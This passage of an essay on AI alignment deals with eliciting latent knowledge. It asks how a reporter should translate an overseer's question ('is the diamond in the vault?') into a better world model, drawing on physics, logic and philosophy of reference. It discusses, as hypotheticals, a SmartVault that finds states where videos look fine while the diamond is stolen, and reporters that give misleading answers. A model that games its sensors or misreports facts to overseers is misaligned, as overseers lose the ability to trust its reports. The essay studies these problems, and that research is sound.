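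The theorem is that if all four conditions hold, *P*(Δ) = 0 for every bounded region Δ. This means the probability of finding the particle there is zero whatever its state, whether the region is the size of an atom, a vault or a galaxy. Since people do detect particles, no acceptable theory of a localised particle can meet all four conditions.

The proof is short, given a lemma that H. J. Borchers published in 1967. Take a region and a copy of it some distance away. Experiments can't find the particle in both at once, and for a short time experiments in the two regions can't affect each other, even if the copy drifts. Borchers' lemma, which needs the condition on energy, makes this brief exclusion permanent, so a particle found in the first region can never turn up in the drifting copy. But if the copy drifts for long enough, it can reach the first region's original position while moving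 more slowly than light, so a particle found in the first region can't be there later. Applying the lemma again extends this to all times, including the moment of the original detection, which is a contradiction unless the experiment could never have found the particle there.

A similar result holds without such a sharp boundary. In *No place for particles in relativistic quantum theories?*, Halvorson and Clifton (2001) considered "unsharp" locations, for which a region gets only a probability between 0 and 1 that may never reach 1. They kept the conditions on movement, energy and commuting, and added that probabilities for separate regions add up and that no state of motion counts as absolute rest. Under these conditions, the probabilities are again zero. Their proof shows that no region can have a probability above 2/3, then uses that limit to derive a lower one of 4/9, then 8/27, and so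 on towards zero.

They also asked whether particles might reappear in quantum field theory, which describes the world in terms of fields but might still let us count the particles in a region. Under similar conditions, the count is zero for every bounded region. This result assumes that the total number of particles never changes, which they admit is true only for fields that don't interact. But they don't think particles reappear when fields do interact, because by another known theorem, such theories have no operator for counting particles at all.

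Someone who wants to keep strict locations has to give up a condition, usually the one about commuting. Malament thinks a detection experiment in one place could then change the odds in another faster than light could travel between them. He declines to argue with anyone who thinks relativity allows this, and treats it as a question for experiment. The physicist Gordon Fleming denies that this follows, because a measurement in a region need not be able to detect that a particle is located there. Halvorson and Clifton reply that it is then unclear what connects the property of being located there to that region rather than another. The dispute continues, and *Spatial Localization of Relativistic Quantum Systems* (2026) points out that several recent ways of defining a particle's location must all violate the commuting condition, given that the probabilities over all of space add up to one.

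An overseer might conclude that the diamond, which consists of such particles, isn't in the vault and never was. Halvorson and Clifton come close to this when they write that experiences of objects in finite regions are "illusory". But they also show why the illusion is so good. For any margin of error, even one in a trillion, there is a particle detector and a measurement confined to the region that always give probabilities within that margin of each other. Real instruments have errors much larger than one in a trillion, so no experimenter could tell the two apart.

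Gale finds this answer "too facile". He argues that what a person believes about things here and now shouldn't depend, even in principle, on the far end of the universe, and that measurement makes little sense unless an instrument can be located with certainty in a finite volume. He is right that using an approximation doesn't explain why it is a good one. This matters for the foundations of physics but much less for the vault, because an owner who says that the diamond is in the vault has never meant that the chance of detecting any trace of it outside is exactly zero.

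Halvorson and Clifton call talk about localised particles a "fiction". For the same reason, that word is too strong for talk about diamonds. If "in the vault" means something like "in the vault as far as anyone could ever measure", then it is true that the diamond is in the vault. The theorems would make *D*(*w*) empty only if strict location were part of what the overseer's words meant. In that case *D*(*w*) would be empty for every object in every state, and a reporter would have to reject all questions about where anything is.

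Halvorson and Clifton also separate the problem of location from the problem of what makes something the same thing over time. They note that the second problem arises even in field theories without relativity, where particles have well-defined locations. So we shouldn't expect a better account of "in" to help with the slow theft.

### What time it is in Andromeda

The question also refers to the moment when the overseer asks it. Classical physics allows only one way to divide history into successive moments, but relativity allows many, one for each state of steady motion, as Malament notes in setting up his theorem.

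The differences are easy to calculate at everyday speeds. Suppose that two observers pass each other at speed *v*, and both ask what is happening right now at a distance *d*, along the line of motion. Their answers refer to moments that differ by

*vd*/*c*²

where *c* is the speed of light. This is the time light needs to cover the distance, multiplied by the observer's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

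The vault might be in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. An overseer who walks towards it at 1 metre per second is moving at about one 300-millionth of the speed of light. One 300-millionth of 2.5 million years is about three days, so the walker's "now" in Andromeda is about three days later than that of a colleague who stays seated. If a thief empties the vault one day after the seated colleague's "now", the colleague's answer is "yes", and the walker's is "no, it was stolen two days ago".

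Defining each overseer's "now" by that overseer's own motion wouldn't give a single lasting answer, because the answer would switch between yes and no each time an overseer pacing up and down turned around. Sitting still wouldn't help much, because the Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, which shifts "now" in Andromeda by a couple of centuries in each direction over the year. People could all get the same answer by agreeing to use the Sun's motion, or the vault's, but this would be a new convention, since nothing in the old use of "now" favours one choice over another.

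On Earth the effect is tiny. For a vault 10,000 kilometres away and an overseer moving at 10 kilometres per second, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit, the shift is about a microsecond. A thief running at 10 metres per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in that time. The descriptions could disagree only if the diamond crossed the threshold within that microsecond, and the word "in" is too vague to distinguish positions a hundredth of a millimetre apart.

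However fast an overseer moves, their choice of "now" can't shift a distant event by more than the time light takes to get there. For a vault on the opposite side of the Earth, that is about four hundredths of a second. Unless the theft happens that close to the time of the question, every overseer gets the same answer.

### What takes an answer away

Relativity therefore changed what "now" means without changing the answer to any question a vault owner has ever asked. Quantum theory did the same for "in", and chemistry for "diamond". In each case people had several ways of applying a word, and the better theory showed that these could give different answers. The original question loses its answer only if they actually do, or if the thing in question was never there.

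A person can encounter such a state without any advanced physics, as with a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time until none of the old ones are left. Modern physics adds many more ways for the features that identify an object to stop occurring together, and it may give a sufficiently capable system the means to bring them about. A diamond looks perfect on video the whole time someone is replacing its atoms, so the SmartVault's search for well-rated videos may fairly easily find states that never occur by accident.

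A change in the basic physics may not be the hardest change to translate. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the right translation from one physics to another would be relatively easy to identify, because scientists could follow how the new structures produce the old ones. Pärnpuu argues that people have been treating several problems as one. When a model becomes more detailed, translating a goal into the new terms may be simple or extremely hard, particularly if the old and new terms have no common measure. The word "miasma", for the bad air that people once blamed for disease, is harder to place in a modern model than "diamond".

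A model can also be too coarse, like the imagined one that predicts societies without referring to individuals. If a state of such a model doesn't specify where a particular diamond is, it will fit descriptions with the diamond in the vault and descriptions with it in a thief's bag. Only information is missing here, even though the question looks indeterminate, and adding detail would rule out one set of descriptions. More detail about the slow theft, however, would not rule out either of the owner's descriptions.

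## Extending the old concept without changing settled answers

More detail about the slow theft won't decide between the owner's two descriptions, but somebody could decide by making a rule about whether a diamond with all new atoms counts as the same diamond. The rule would keep every answer that people already agree on. A great many rules would meet these conditions, so this is a less modest thing to ask of a reporter than it sounds.

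### Conservative extensions

Logicians define precisely what it means to add to a theory without disturbing it. A theory here is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. A larger theory is a *conservative extension* of a smaller one if it proves everything the smaller one proves and nothing new in the smaller one's vocabulary.

Suppose a jeweller has a small theory about stones, with the single term "heavier than" and two axioms. No stone is heavier than itself, and if *a* is heavier than *b* and *b* is heavier than *c*, then *a* is heavier than *c*. The jeweller now adds the term "lighter than", with the axiom that *a* is lighter than *b* exactly when *b* is heavier than *a*. The larger theory proves new things, such as that no stone is lighter than itself, but they all contain the new term. The extension is conservative because the jeweller can turn any proof of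 a statement about "heavier than" alone into a proof from the old axioms, by replacing every "*a* is lighter than *b*" with "*b* is heavier than *a*".

It would be different if the jeweller added the name "Max" and the axiom that Max is heavier than every other stone. The theory would then prove that some stone is heavier than every other stone, a claim that doesn't mention Max. The old axioms can't prove this, because they allow for a world with just two stones, both the same weight.

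Better theories of the physical world seldom meet this standard. People value a new theory largely because it makes new predictions that can be stated in old words. Chemistry implies that a diamond will burn if it gets hot enough in oxygen, and people could talk about diamonds, heat and burning long before they had chemistry. A better theory also tends to contradict the old one. Classical physics implies that two events that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone, and relativity implies that they often aren't. A consistent theory can't be an extension, conservative or not, of a theory it contradicts.

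According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in 1962 that nobody can define the main concepts of some theories in the terms of their rivals, or even connect the two by a correct empirical statement. His examples included temperature and Newton's concepts of mass, length and time. If he was right, a new theory may not contain the old concepts at all, so there would be nothing to extend. But even if the concept of length was replaced, nobody had to take back a judgement about whether a diamond was in a vault.

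### Keeping the answers and giving up the theory

An overseer can therefore ask for a rule that keeps the old answers about particular cases, even if it drops the general beliefs behind them. Let *W* be all the states of the better model, let *S* be the states in which the old question already had a settled answer, and let *f*(*w*) be that answer for each *w* in *S*. A *verdict-preserving extension* is a rule *g* that answers "yes" or "no" for every state in *W* and agrees with *f* on every state in *S*. For example, someone who adopts the vault's own "now" as the official one gives up the belief in a single shared present but still gets the usual answers about vaults on Earth. The International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" was not verdict-preserving, because it changed the settled answer for Pluto from "yes" to "no".

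Two of the earlier cases had no settled answer. In one, someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one. In the other, someone takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it from the same atoms. The table gives four rules for deciding whether the diamond is still in the vault. Each rule also requires an intact stone of the right form, so the answer for a heap of dust is "no".

| What the stone in the vault must have | Every atom replaced | Taken apart and rebuilt |
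|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of the original atoms | "No" | "Yes" |
| An unbroken history | "Yes" | "No" |
| Either of these | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Both of these | "No" | "No" |

All four rules preserve the settled answers. They give "yes" for an untouched diamond and for one that has lost a trillion atoms, and "no" if a thief has swapped the diamond for another stone. The two open cases, with two possible answers each, allow four combinations, and each rule gives a different one.

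With *n* open cases, there are 2ⁿ ways to extend the concept without changing a settled answer. Ten open cases allow 1,024 extensions, and three hundred allow about 10⁹⁰. Each ruling on an open case halves the number, but collecting more cases that are already settled doesn't reduce it, because all the extensions agree on those.

Most of these extensions are absurd. One, for example, accepts a slow replacement only if it finishes on a Tuesday. A system that prefers simple rules would discard nearly all of these extensions, but the four rules in the table are about equally simple, and a sensible person could defend any of them.

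A commenter on the 2022 essay *Implications of automated ontology identification* raised a similar problem. Two situations could produce the same labelled examples but have different right answers for some new case, so no method could be certain of that answer. One of the essay's writers replied that this would make it impossible to learn the difference between cats and dogs from labelled photographs, which computers do very well. But cats differ from dogs in many ways at once, and ordinary photographs keep those differences together. The slow theft is hard because it separates features that always appeared together in the examples.

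### Matching two models by their structure

Perhaps the structure of the two models could settle the choice. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a way to do this for goals. Programmers may define a system's goal in terms of one model of the world, and the system may replace that model with a better one in which the goal has no clear meaning. A yes-or-no question is a special case of such a goal, with a value of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

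De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. A table *T*ˣ gives the probability of each move when the agent takes action *x*, and a table *A* gives the probability of each reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 marks the new one.

A map φ translates each new state into probabilities over the old states. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. A second map translates from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, though it may not be an exact inverse.

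With good maps, either model could stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one could translate its state into the old model, let the old model make the prediction, and translate the result back. Let *K* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions that is zero when they are the same. De Blanc's procedure looks for the two maps that make this sum as small as possible:

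Σₓ *K*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *K*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *K*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *K*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

(The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each term with an *A*, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. The version above follows the paper's description in words.)

The paper's example is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and reported the best result:

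| Cell in the new corridor | Where φ sends it in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Cell 1 |
| 2 | Cell 2 |
| 3 (middle) | Cell 2 or cell 3, with probability about ½ each |
| 4 | Cell 3 |
| 5 (right end) | Cell 4 (right end) |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc also reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the recovery, because the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time and as each of its neighbours about 36% of the time.

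If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, the middle cell would be worth about ½. That number would be a misleading answer to a question about whether the agent is in cell 2, because the agent knows exactly where it is. The procedure has averaged two ways of extending "cell 2", and nobody has chosen between them.

The answers at the two ends are correct partly because the agent can tell when it has reached one. A diamond with all new atoms looks the same as the original, weighs the same, and responds the same way to everything the vault can do. If the old model contains only the states "in the vault" and "gone", φ will very probably map this diamond to "in the vault". If the owner cared about the original atoms, the sum would not reflect that. Even the settled "no" for a swapped stone might change if the sensors could never detect the swap.

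De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

### Concepts that every good model must contain

Some concepts may be safer to translate than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is sure to exist, whatever concepts the other party uses. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain these predictions with different *latents* (variables that nobody observes directly). Alice wants to be certain that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could in principle work out hers.

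The answer depends on two conditions:

- *Mediation*: to someone who already knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- *Redundancy*: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is a standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any moderately large chunk gives almost exactly the temperature of the whole. Given that temperature, the motion of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help predict their motion in a distant chunk.

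Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation. Then any information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share must pass through Bob's latent. Redundancy means that Alice's latent is information they share, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent satisfying mediation that Bob might use. Bob could use *X*₁, because someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ from hearing *X*₁ again, so *X*₁ alone must determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine it too. This is the redundancy condition, so among latents that satisfy mediation, the natural ones are exactly those that are certain to translate.

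The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin. By the theorem, someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

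Temperature was also one of Feyerabend's examples of a concept that doesn't carry over from one theory to another. His claim is compatible with there being a function from Bob's variable to Alice's, because such a function doesn't require the two agents to mean the same thing by their words. For an overseer who wants correct readings, the function matters more than shared meaning.

But the guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of *X*₁ and *X*₂ and on how to divide the world into those two parts. A natural latent also doesn't always exist, and a proof that a translation exists doesn't show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

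In the diamond example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be a jeweller's inspections of the stone in January and in December. Its size, cut and flaws are close to a natural latent, since either inspection reveals them and they explain why the two reports agree. A predictor that explains both inspections must therefore contain them in some form. But these features are the same whether or not somebody replaced the atoms between inspections, so they can't settle whether the owner still has the same diamond.

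An approximate guarantee is also weakest for rare cases. Suppose "the stone with the original atoms" and "the stone with the unbroken history" would get different answers only after a slow theft, and both agents give such a theft a probability of one in a trillion. Somebody who knew one answer would have at most about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits of uncertainty about the other. By this measure, the two concepts would be practically identical, even though the owner's whole problem is the difference between them.

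### Answering only where the extensions agree

A reporter could consult all the reasonable extensions instead of picking one. It would answer "yes" if they all give "yes", "no" if they all give "no", and neither otherwise. This is *supervaluation*, the method van Fraassen used for compound statements about things that don't exist.

With the four rules in the table, the reporter would answer "yes" for a diamond that has lost a trillion atoms and neither "yes" nor "no" for one whose atoms are all new. It would still accept that the diamond is either in the vault or not, because this is true under every rule.

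Oddly, this means an "or" question can have an answer when neither of its parts does. Suppose the slow thief builds a second stone from the stolen atoms and keeps it in a bag, and only the rules about original atoms and unbroken history are admissible. The first rule puts the diamond in the bag, and the second puts it in the vault. So the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault or in the bag?" is "yes", although neither "Is it in the vault?" nor "Is it in the bag?" has an answer. Some philosophers consider this a serious defect, but an overseer might find the "yes" useful because it rules out the diamond being anywhere else.

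Which open cases the reporter can answer depends on which extensions count as admissible. If all 2ⁿ do, half give "yes" and half "no" for each open case, so the reporter answers none of them and only repeats the old verdicts. To get an answer to an open case, someone has to exclude every extension that gives the opposite answer. Supervaluation doesn't determine which extensions to exclude, but it does keep the reporter from inventing answers in the meantime.

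The philosopher Hartry Field treated the word "mass" in much the same way in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Relativity distinguishes a body's proper mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that "mass", as Newtonians used the word, *partially* referred to both quantities without determinately referring to either.

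A one-carat diamond has a proper mass of 0.2 grams. At 60% of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 0.25 grams. The answer to "Is its mass more than 0.1 grams?" is then "yes" for both kinds of mass, but the answer to "Is its mass more than 0.22 grams?" is "yes" only for relativistic mass. At 10 kilometres per second the two masses differ by less than one part in a billion, so Newtonians had no practical reason to distinguish them.

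Partial reference also explains how people can be wrong without any one belief being the mistake. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. They also believed that mass doesn't change with speed, which is true only of proper mass. Each belief is true on one reading of "mass", but neither reading makes both true. Most physicists today use "mass" for proper mass, which is a reasonable choice but isn't evidence that Newton already meant proper mass.

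Sometimes the admissible extensions differ even on whether the old concept applies to anything. Papineau (1996) considers whether connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, implies that there are no beliefs. It does if the definition of "belief" requires a certain internal causal structure, and otherwise it doesn't. Papineau concludes that the matter is indeterminate. An overseer's question could likewise have a plain answer on one definition of a term but rest on a false presupposition on another.

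### Keeping the odds

People hold many of their beliefs only to some degree, and a new possibility can unsettle those too. In standard Bayesian learning, people assign probabilities to the possibilities they can think of, and evidence then rules some of them out. This gives no guidance about a possibility they had never considered. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when people become aware of a new possibility, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old ones should stay the same:

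*P*(*s*) / *P*(*t*) = *P*⁺(*s*) / *P*⁺(*t*)

where *s* and *t* are old possibilities and *P*⁺ is the probability after awareness has grown. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe and a 10% chance that a thief has carried it off. The overseer then hears about slow replacement and gives it 1%. The other two possibilities should shrink to 89.1% and 9.9%, which keeps the ratio at nine to one.

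In Karni and Vierø's model, a possibility specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts with two possible consequences make four possibilities. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, and the original four lose probability in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Discovering a third act instead raises the number to eight, because each original possibility splits in two, and the same ratios then hold between the total probabilities of the pairs. This rule of preserving ratios follows from assumptions about people's choices. One is that people don't change their preferences between two options that differ only in possibilities they already knew about.

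This is the probabilistic counterpart of a verdict-preserving extension, and it leaves the same gap. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model doesn't determine how probable the new events are, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where people's starting probabilities come from either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice of these probabilities. But even a complete set of probabilities would not settle what words mean. An overseer could be certain that somebody had replaced every atom in the stone and still not know whether to call it the same diamond.

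The rule about ratios is also doubtful. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner, supposedly working late, going into their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the pair might be planning a surprise party, which hadn't occurred to the person. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, although both were old possibilities.

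Special relativity is another example. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered the theory. After Einstein proposed it and physicists accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in two older ideas: that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and that it doesn't. Similarly, an overseer who sees the diamond on video and is therefore 99% sure it is safe should become less sure on learning that thieves can put a screen in front of the lens.

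Defenders of the rule can divide such cases into two steps. People first become aware of the new possibility and keep the old ratios, then learn something from it and revise them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since nothing further has happened to the person. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues for a different division, in which people have to revise their picture of the possibilities before it makes sense to ask how they should extend their beliefs. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), has generalised the original model so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities, which is closer to what happens when a better ontology replaces an old one.

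The objection matters for verdicts as well as for odds. An overseer who called the diamond safe because of the video would not want a rule that preserved that answer after they learned about the screen. So a settled answer should mean one that competent people would still give if they knew all the facts, not just one they have given so far.

### Extending a little at a time

It may seem safer to extend a concept by only a small amount. *Implications of automated ontology identification* contains an argument that even this would lead to trouble. The essay imagines a method that takes a predictor and a finite set of labelled examples, and produces a reporter. The argument starts from these premises:

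1. The overseer's question has a true answer, "yes" or "no", in every case in some large set *C*.
2. People can answer it perfectly in a smaller *easy set*, and they can recognise the cases in that set.
3. The method is safe. From correct examples it always produces a *conservative reporter*, which never says "yes" when the true answer is "no". (The name has nothing to do with conservative extensions in logic.)
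4. The method is helpful, because the reporter says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
5. As long as some cases in *C* remain outside the easy set, people can train another predictor whose calculations contain what the method needs for the next step.

By the third premise, any "yes" outside the easy set is correct. People can therefore add that case to the easy set, draw new examples from the larger set, and run the method again. They can also combine the old reporter with the new one and accept a "yes" from either, since neither gives a wrong "yes". Nothing in the premises stops this process before it covers all of *C*, at which point a few easy examples would have settled every case.

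The essay adds two more premises to explain why this is hard to believe:

6. How to extend a concept to an unfamiliar case depends on what people want the concept for.
7. The examples contained only answers to factual questions, and no information about what people want.

The essay illustrates its sixth premise with a story about a paragliding event whose organisers divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers had several sensible ways to classify this pilot, and they chose one according to their goals. The essay asks where a method with no information about goals would get the information it needs to make such choices correctly. Its writers suspect that no method can be both safe and helpful in this sense, but say they have no proof.

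Commenters found several gaps in the argument, one of which involves the essay's own example of a program that decides whether Hungarian texts are about astrology. An improved version might learn only that a space at the end of a text makes no difference. Each round would then settle texts with one more space at the end, and the process could go on forever without settling any harder text. The essay concedes that it hasn't shown the process reaches the end.

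Another commenter calculated what happens if the reporter is slightly imperfect. Suppose a vault has twenty switches, and so about a million possible settings, half of which are safe. If each step adds one setting and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, the chance of completing all the steps without an error is less than 1 in 10²²². One of the essay's writers agreed that demanding perfect accuracy was unreasonable and that the safety condition probably needs weakening.

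Several people objected that repetition can't create information. If the first examples were enough to settle the later cases, a good method could have settled them at once, and if they weren't, running the method again won't help. The reply was that repetition might just be a long calculation that extracts what the examples already contained, and that nobody knows how much that is.

A more damaging comment was that *C* changes during the essay. In the first premise, it contains only cases that have a true answer. By the sixth, it includes open cases, unfamiliar ones in which people have to decide how to use the word. If *C* is limited to cases with true answers, the process could cover all of it without deciding any open case. But if the open cases are included, they have no true answer for a safe method to get right.

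The reporter would still have to recognise where *C* ends, even if a planner acted only on its clear answers. The essay's case is stronger here, because knowing when to stop may also require knowing what people want. One of its writers gave the example of a robot whose planned operation on a pet dog would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, so the mirrored dog would starve with every organ in perfect order, because it could not live on any food that now exists on Earth. An owner who had never heard of handed molecules would ask whether the dog was healthy, not whether it would be able to eat.

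A mirrored diamond would be fine, since a diamond's crystal lattice has no handedness and the owner wouldn't mind if the cut were reversed. Moving or turning the diamond or the dog is harmless too. So a reporter can't use geometry alone to identify which changes take a question beyond the cases it was meant to cover. It has to account for the owner wanting a dog that stays alive and a diamond that sparkles.

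The best reply in the thread returned to the pilot example. If every licensed pilot in the examples was experienced and every unlicensed pilot was inexperienced, a system could detect that the two features had always occurred together and decline to judge a pilot who had only one of them. The same method could catch the slow theft, in which matter and history no longer go together, and the mirrored dog, because a dog's molecules match its food in all ordinary examples. It would also raise an alarm about the mirrored diamond, which the owner could quickly dismiss. But an unusual plan might separate thousands of features that normally occur together, and the owner would not have time to check them all.

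## Rescuing the concept by finding what plays its part

Rescuing a concept starts from what people used it for, such as explaining why ice melts near a fire, whereas a verdict-preserving extension starts from the answers they have already given. The next step in a rescue is to find whatever serves that purpose in the better model and apply the old word to it, even if it is nothing like what people had imagined.

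### Heat and moving particles

Arbital explains the idea by supposing that people valued warmth for its own sake. They would want the world itself to be warm, not just to feel warm, much as people want their friends to really be happy.

Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People get no pleasant sense of warmth from picturing particles knocking into each other. Some might conclude that science has shown heat doesn't exist, and that hot water only tricks the nerves into firing. Others might conclude that they have learned what heat is. The bath is as hot as before, and its heat consists of moving particles.

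Arbital recommends keeping the heat. By default, people should feel about the moving particles as they felt about heat, and anyone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should go on preferring them. (A utility function is a mathematical description of what somebody values, which is why the article calls this "rescuing the utility function".)

The example works well because the motion of particles explains what people already knew about heat. Fast particles hit slow ones and speed them up, so heat passes from hot things to cold things. If the water molecules in an ice cube shake hard enough, they break the bonds that hold them in place, and the ice melts. Explaining these facts doesn't require a separate ingredient called heat. Arbital also gives the simpler example of a sock, which is still a sock even though it consists of threads.

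All this is a norm, and Arbital presents it as one. Someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be consistent, and so would someone who transferred that care to moving particles, and physics gives no reason to prefer either response. Arbital addresses people who haven't made up their minds, and argues that it wouldn't be very sensible to end up valuing nothing because the world turned out to have parts.

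### From values to questions

An overseer's question asks for a fact, so a reporter can't use a norm about values as it stands. An argument for carrying it over might go like this:

1. The overseer's concept explained something.
2. Something in the better model explains the same thing.
3. What the overseer wants to know depends on whatever does the explaining.
4. So the reporter should answer as though the overseer's word referred to that thing.

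Some useful concepts don't explain anything. Arbital describes Alice, who believes firmly in private property and then realises that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with the public air. She could reasonably decide that she owns a changing collection of atoms and leave the rest of her theory as it was. Ownership determines who may do what with a thing and never explained how atoms behave, but the rescue still succeeds. "Now" is similar, since people use it mainly to coordinate, and any convention they share will serve. So the argument needs to start from the broader premise that the concept did some job, and the reporter has to know which job.

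The better model may also lack anything that does the same job. According to Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, what people value depends on latent (unobserved) variables in their own models of the world. Some of these variables correspond to real patterns. An alien with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees, so it would have a reason to represent the pattern that people call "tree". Probably nothing in the world corresponds to "ghost" or "perpetual motion machine". The pointers problem is to work out which latent variables correspond to something in the world, and to what.

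Formal work on honesty can leave this problem out. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. In their set-up, each question names one variable in a model of the environment and asks for its value. This is a sensible way to isolate the problem of honesty, but it assumes that somebody has already decided which variable each of the overseer's words refers to.

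The premise about what the overseer wants to know is the most doubtful. A jeweller who asks about a diamond may care only about the lattice, which explains the sparkle, but an owner who inherited the stone from a grandmother may care about its history, which doesn't explain how it looks. Someone who rescues their own concept of heat knows both the old picture and the new one, but an overseer who gets an answer based on a rescued concept knows only the old picture and will go on reasoning with it.

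### The same chair

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that models the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, while its overseers think about rigid bodies that stay the same. An overseer asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" A reporter that looked for something unchanged would find nothing, but Christiano and colleagues think it should say "yes". In the overseer's model, the chair at 7:06 pm looks practically identical to the chair at 7:05 because it is the same chair. The fields also explain the resemblance, because they form a stable pattern that lasts unless disturbed.

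The same paper uses a miniature world, the Game of Life, in which one can check such a translation exactly. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The predictor tracks every cell, but the imaginary humans see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid. They think in terms of objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

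A D is what players of the game call a glider, a group of five living cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one place further along the diagonal. Gliders aren't in the rules, and the cells that make one up keep changing. Still, if a D is at (4, 10) at step 30 and someone asks where it will be at step 34, the right answer is (5, 11). The reporter finds it by treating the D as a pattern of cells.

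The answer about the chair has to change if somebody secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with a carefully chosen copy. The chair at 7:06 looks the same as before, but only because somebody chose a copy that matched. If they replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, Christiano and colleagues find it less clear whether to call it the same chair. They think it would still be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

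This gives the owner of the diamond a reason to call it gone after the slow theft, which the list of settled answers didn't provide. An ordinary diamond looks the same from year to year because strong bonds hold its atoms in place, whereas during the slow theft it looks the same because a thief keeps putting new atoms in the right positions. But people who replace the planks of a ship also choose planks that match, and many of us would say that they still have their ship. And if the owner's concept was meant to explain the sparkle, the new lattice explains it as well as the old one did. Rescuing the concept can therefore settle whether the diamond is gone, but only after somebody has decided what "the same diamond" was meant to explain.

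### Miasma at a party

In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the AI attributes flu to viruses, while its overseers blame miasma. Ten people fall ill after a party. If miasma is the overseers' only explanation for why guests at one party fall ill together, Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say miasma was present. Something real produces these clusters of illness, and the overseers have been tracking it under that name, however badly they describe it.

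Now suppose a bioterrorist looks up the guest list and poisons everyone on it. The pattern of illness is the same, and the overseers may well blame miasma again. This time the model shouldn't agree, because the poisoner reproduced the usual pattern only "by coincidence".

Christiano and colleagues offer both verdicts as intuitions. They expect the boundaries to be fuzzier than for the chair, since the overseers' idea of miasma is less accurate than their idea of a chair. They also say they would never accept a miasma case as a compelling counterexample to a training method, because deciding what the AI should say would be a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

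The poisoner example shows that a rescue takes two steps. The reporter has to find out what usually causes such clusters of illness, and then check whether the same thing caused this one. If it simply applied "miasma" to whatever had made these guests ill, it would count the poison as miasma. The same precaution applies to the SmartVault. When a thief puts a screen in front of the lens, the screen explains the picture of a diamond, but a reporter that therefore called the screen a diamond would serve the overseer badly.

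### Several candidates, or none

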